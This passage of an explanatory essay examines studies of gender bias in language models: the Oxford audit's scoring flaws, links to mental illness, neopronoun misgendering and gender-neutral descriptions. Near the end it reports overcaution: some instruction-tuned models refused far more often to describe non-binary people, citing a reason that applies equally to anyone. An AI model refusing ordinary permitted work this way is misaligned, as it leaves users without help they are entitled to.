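In every model, the most likely of the seven endings was always "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama model and Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models, matched the folk view for all ten characteristics. The folk–subversive score was positive for all 16 models, ranging from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral. The score tended to rise with model size, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical).

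The researchers also compared the gender terms with 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the largest T5 model, all five terms other than "a man" and "a woman" were less likely than the median noun. In Mixtral, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

The researchers think these patterns also harm people the five terms don't describe. If a model ties womanhood to the ability to conceive, it misrepresents cisgender women (women classified as female at birth) who can't or don't want to become pregnant.

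### Problems with the folk–subversive score

The formula printed in the paper cannot have produced the published scores. It is

(1/|*G*|) Σ δ(*g*, *s*) log *P*(*g* | *s*),

where the sum covers every gender term *g* and sex characteristic *s*, and |*G*| is the number of gender terms. The factor δ is +1 for the ending that fits the folk view and −1 for each of the others, so every prompt has one positive term and six negative ones. Suppose that a model gives all seven endings a probability of 1%. Each prompt then contributes log 0.01 − 6 log 0.01, or about 23. Adding up ten prompts and dividing by seven gives 32.9, although the model favours no ending over another. That is ten times the highest score in the paper, and the probabilities in the study were often far below 1%, which would push the result higher still.

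The researchers must have averaged the terms in some other way, but neither the method section nor the appendix explains how. The caption for these scores also refers to six gender terms, but the method section lists seven.

Averaging the six negative terms would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a model ignores sex characteristics and, after every prompt, gives "a man" and "a woman" a probability of 1% each and the five rarer terms one in a million each. The average for the six "subversive" endings is much lower than the value for the "folk" ending, so the score is about 7.7. A high score may therefore mean only that "genderfluid" is a rare word. If larger models predict rare words less often in these sentences, their scores could rise without a stronger link between gender and sex.

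The sex–gender ratio is better evidence because it compares the same ending after two prompts, so the word's rarity largely cancels out. It mostly supports the researchers' claim. "A man" was usually more likely after male characteristics and "a woman" after female ones, and the pattern was more consistent in larger models. For the other five terms, the results varied from model to model.

Model size is also hard to separate from age and training data, since GPT-2's training text ends in 2017 and Llama's in 2023. But in each of the five families, the largest model had a higher folk–subversive score than the smallest. If size made no difference, the largest model would score higher in all five only about 3% of the time. The trend is probably real, but it is unclear how much of it concerns sex rather than rare words.

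### Less likely than "windscreen"

Language models process text as *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of words. If a model splits "nonbinary" into "non", "bi" and "nary", the researchers multiply the probabilities of the three pieces. If these were, for example, 1%, 50% and 90%, the word's probability would be 0.45%. This correctly gives the probability of that exact spelling, but a word can never be more likely than its least likely piece. The model may also assign some of the probability to another spelling, such as "non-binary".

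The researchers matched the random nouns to the gender terms roughly by number of letters, not by number of tokens or word frequency. A rare word that splits into several tokens could easily score lower than a common noun for reasons unrelated to gender. Grammar favors the gender terms, because "genderfluid" can properly complete "The person who has testosterone is" and "windscreen" can't. This makes the low scores more surprising, but they don't show that a model lacks a meaningful representation of the terms. Someone who knows exactly what "two-spirit" means would rarely expect it after a remark about testosterone. Asking the models to explain or use the terms would have been a more direct test.

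Population frequencies could explain some of the other results. Most people with a prostate are men, so a model that predicts ordinary text well will rank "a man" first. In *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025), an article about the study, Hafner replies that testosterone does not determine anyone's gender. A cisgender woman with polycystic ovary syndrome, a trans woman and an intersex person may all have high levels of it.

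This reply is stronger for hormones than for prostates. Nearly every adult has some testosterone, so population frequencies alone would make "a man" and "a woman" about equally likely after that prompt. The models probably learned that people write about testosterone mainly when they write about men. For prostates, "a man" is usually correct, and a better test would be whether a model can handle an exception once a user describes one. Predicting that a patient with a prostate is a man does no harm if the model accepts a correction.

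### Gender terms and mental illness

For the third requirement, the researchers used prompts such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and 110 conditions, 40 mental and 70 physical. Compared with "a man", the gender-diverse terms generally raised the probability of mental conditions more than physical ones. In GPT-2, "transgender" raised "post-traumatic stress" the most. Across the largest models of the five families, the three most strongly associated conditions included body dysmorphia eight times. People with this disorder fixate on a supposed flaw in their appearance.

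*Gender Trouble in Language Models* describes the pattern as consistent, but it was clearer in some models than in others. Its figures mark a significant difference between mental and physical conditions for all six gender terms in the largest GPT-2 model, but for only two in the largest Llama model and none in the smaller RoBERTa model.

Some of the association may come from medical history. Psychiatrists classified gender variance as a disorder for decades, and the American diagnostic manual replaced "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria" only in 2013. Gender dysphoria, distress about a mismatch between one's gender and body, was not among the 110 conditions. "Body dysmorphia" sounds similar and also concerns bodies, so some models may have confused the two.

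Real differences in health could also contribute. If discrimination makes depression more common among trans people, health articles will mention the two together. The researchers did not compare the associations with medical evidence, which they considered beyond the study's scope, but they argue that some are plainly spurious. For instance, GPT-2 linked "coronavirus" less strongly with every gender-diverse term than with "a man". GPT-2's training text predates the pandemic, so this is a fair example of an association that doesn't reflect medical risk.

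A ratio also doesn't show how likely the model is to mention a condition at all. If the probability of "post-traumatic stress" rises from one in a billion to eight in a billion, the log ratio is about 2.1, but the model would still almost never write the phrase.

The researchers are most concerned about *diagnostic overshadowing*, in which a clinician wrongly attributes a patient's physical problem to their mental health. They did not measure it. They acknowledge that such risks are "still poorly understood" and advise against using language models in healthcare where biased decisions could worsen existing inequalities. A swap audit could test the risk by giving a model two descriptions of chest pain that differ only in whether the patient is "a man" or "a nonbinary person", and checking whether it recommends a heart test for both.

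All 16 were base models, which companies usually train further before releasing them as chatbots. Hafner says the findings show that attempts to remove sexist replies are only "surface-level", but the audit can't show this because it did not compare models before and after that further training. It does show what some models were like beforehand. The researchers' own argument is more cautious. They say later training might strengthen the folk view if the people who rate a model's replies hold it.

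### Pronouns that a user has already stated

Misgendering is easier to connect with harm, because a person has said how others should refer to them and the system refers to them differently. The *MISGENDERED* benchmark (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) includes *neopronouns*, which are newer alternatives to "he", "she" and "they". One item gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe" and "xem" and asks the model to complete a request to lend Aamari a history book. A model that chooses "her" instead of "xem" misgenders Aamari. According to *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), which updates the benchmark, models in the original study chose correctly 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for gender-neutral pronouns and 7.6% for neopronouns.

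Those models are now old, but more recent ones had similar difficulties. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested tended to replace neopronouns, most often with "he" or "she". Larger models and those with more safety training did better overall. Accuracy for neopronouns was still well below that for "he" and "she", and varied more when the researchers repeated the test. In one example, GPT-4o avoided pronouns by writing that an auditor "will provide feedback independently". These results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 use neopronouns, and those models may do much better.

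Tokenization may explain the errors. A common way to build a model's vocabulary starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text. "She" soon becomes one token because it is so common, but the process may stop while the rarer "xyr" is still split into "x" and "yr". The model then has to learn the pronoun from very few examples, using fragments that also occur in unrelated words.

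Splitting pronouns into fragments can't fully explain the low accuracy. "They" is one of the most common words in English and normally has its own token, yet accuracy for gender-neutral pronouns in the original benchmark was less than half that for "he" and "she". In the models' training data, "they" mostly referred to groups, so the number of examples that use a pronoun for one person probably matters too.

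Misgendering gives the category account its best support so far, since removing stereotypes about women and men would not teach a model to use "xe". But a language model can already write any word, so its failure to use "xe" is not caused by a missing option. More training examples might fix it without anyone settling how many genders there are. Misgendering also happens when the right category is one of the usual two, as when a chatbot calls a trans woman "he" after she has asked for "she".

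### Describing people without naming their gender

Leaving gender categories out of a text doesn't stop readers from using them. Some guidelines recommend that an image-captioning system write "a person with short hair" when it doesn't know someone's gender. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (September 2026) examines 316 such phrases, including "a chiseled jawline", taken from novels, language models and people shown pictures of faces (26 AI-generated images and 22 photographs). Researchers asked 304 US adults how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person as having each feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one of the three, so they couldn't compare genders directly.

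Participants linked 53% of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. The differences were clearest for phrases rated highest for women and lowest for men, or the reverse, with non-binary people in between. Phrases rated highest for non-binary people were the rarest, and participants agreed least in their ratings of that group.

Among phrases that people had written while looking at the pictures, a higher rating for women usually meant a lower one for men (a correlation of −0.61), whereas the two ratings tended to rise together among phrases from novels (0.27). The faces in the pictures mixed gender-typical and untypical features, and the writers were asked about gender before they wrote their descriptions, which may have encouraged gendered answers. The 53% figure therefore may not apply to captions in general. Participants also read the phrases without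 context, and their ratings may reflect stereotypes that they know but don't believe.

The researchers put the same questions to 16 language models. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings correlated most strongly with the average human ratings (0.67), and GPT-OSS-20B's correlated least (0.17). As a group, the models matched human ratings better for women and non-binary people than for men. This counts against a broad claim that language models have no meaningful representation of non-binary people, although most of these models were not in the Oxford audit and the study used only one term.

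Some models declined to answer far more often about non-binary people than about women or men. One model's stated reason was that non-binary people can have any eye shape, which is equally true of women. Refusals came almost entirely from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions, while the corresponding base models rarely refused. Later training therefore seems to have added a difference in treatment. A user who wanted help describing a non-binary character could find the chatbot less useful than a user describing a woman.

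### Would more categories help?

Someone persuaded by Butler might not see adding "nonbinary" to a menu as much of an improvement, because the system would still use fixed labels, only three instead of two. Calado explains Butler's view that a binary gets its meaning partly from what it excludes, its "necessary outside". A longer list also excludes people, and each new label can acquire its own norms. For example, a developer who trained an image generator on the average ratings for "a non-binary person" would be building in a norm for how nonbinary people are supposed to look.

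Even the Oxford audit's list is a problem, because it compares "transgender" with "a man" as separate sentence endings, although a trans man is both. If he takes testosterone, the sentence "The person who has testosterone is a man" describes him correctly, yet it counts as evidence for the folk view in the folk–subversive score.

The objection is much stronger when a program infers the label than when people choose it. A nonbinary person who must pick "male" or "female" on a form gives a false answer either way. A third option prevents that, even if it describes them imperfectly. Letting people select several options or change their answer later, as in the clinic's redesigned record, makes the label less fixed.

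A classifier with more gender categories could do more damage. Suppose 100 of a website's 10,000 users are nonbinary, and a classifier correctly identifies 90 of them but also labels 5% of everyone else as nonbinary. That 5% is 495 people, so only 90 of the 585 users with the label, or about 15%, are nonbinary. The classifier has misgendered hundreds of people, and it may have exposed 90 who had not told anyone.

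The Oxford audit suggests raising a model's *temperature*, another remedy that doesn't need a list of gender categories. This setting, *T*, controls how often the model writes something other than the most likely word. It replaces each probability *P* with a value proportional to *P*^(1/*T*). If a model gives "he" 90% and "they" 10% for an imaginary doctor, it writes "they" 10% of the time at *T* = 1, about 1% of the time at *T* = 0.5, and almost never as *T* approaches zero. A low temperature therefore makes the most common choice nearly universal. The audit argues that more varied output, seen by millions of users, could help to change norms.

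This could work for fictional doctors, where no particular pronoun is correct, but it would be a bad way to write about Aamari, who wants "xe" every time. Raising the temperature would also add little variety if a model gives "genderfluid" a probability of one in a trillion.

Further training, called *fine-tuning*, could change the probabilities. *Gender Trouble in Word Embeddings*, an audit of the language model BERT, concluded that a single trained model can't adapt as norms change, but that fine-tuning might work. Developers would have to repeat it and would still have to choose whose usage to train the model on.

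### Testing the two repairs

Researchers could begin by replacing the folk–subversive score with one that is zero when a model ignores sex characteristics. For testosterone and estrogen, it would be

log [*P*(man | testosterone) / *P*(man | estrogen)] − log [*P*(woman | testosterone) / *P*(woman | estrogen)].

Each word appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so differences in rarity and spelling mostly cancel. Comparing the same models' scores before and after chatbot training would show whether that training changes the link between gender and sex or only what the chatbot tends to write.

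Measuring harm requires a different experiment. Researchers could make two modified versions of a medical chatbot, one trained to avoid stereotypes about women and men, and the other trained on examples that separate gender from anatomy and include a wider range of genders. Doctors would then judge replies from the original and both modified versions to the same patients' questions, without knowing which version produced each one.

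Suppose the original chatbot gave wrong advice to 12% of trans and nonbinary patients. If the version with fewer stereotypes gave wrong advice to only 4%, the association account would explain most of the harm. If that version still gave wrong advice to 11% and the version with wider categories did so to 4%, the category account would be right about these patients. The researchers should also check the advice given to everyone else, because a chatbot that became too cautious about anatomy might stop reminding women about screening. They should also ask patients how the chatbot addressed them, since it could give good medical advice and still use the wrong pronoun.

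This experiment could show which repair reduces harm, but not whether Sam is a man. By Byrne's definition, if "female" is meant in its reproductive sense, Sam is a woman, and the chatbot's mistake was to rely on the "M" on his record. On Butler's later view, its mistake was to treat being a man as ruling out having a cervix. Either way, the chatbot should have asked Sam whether he had one.
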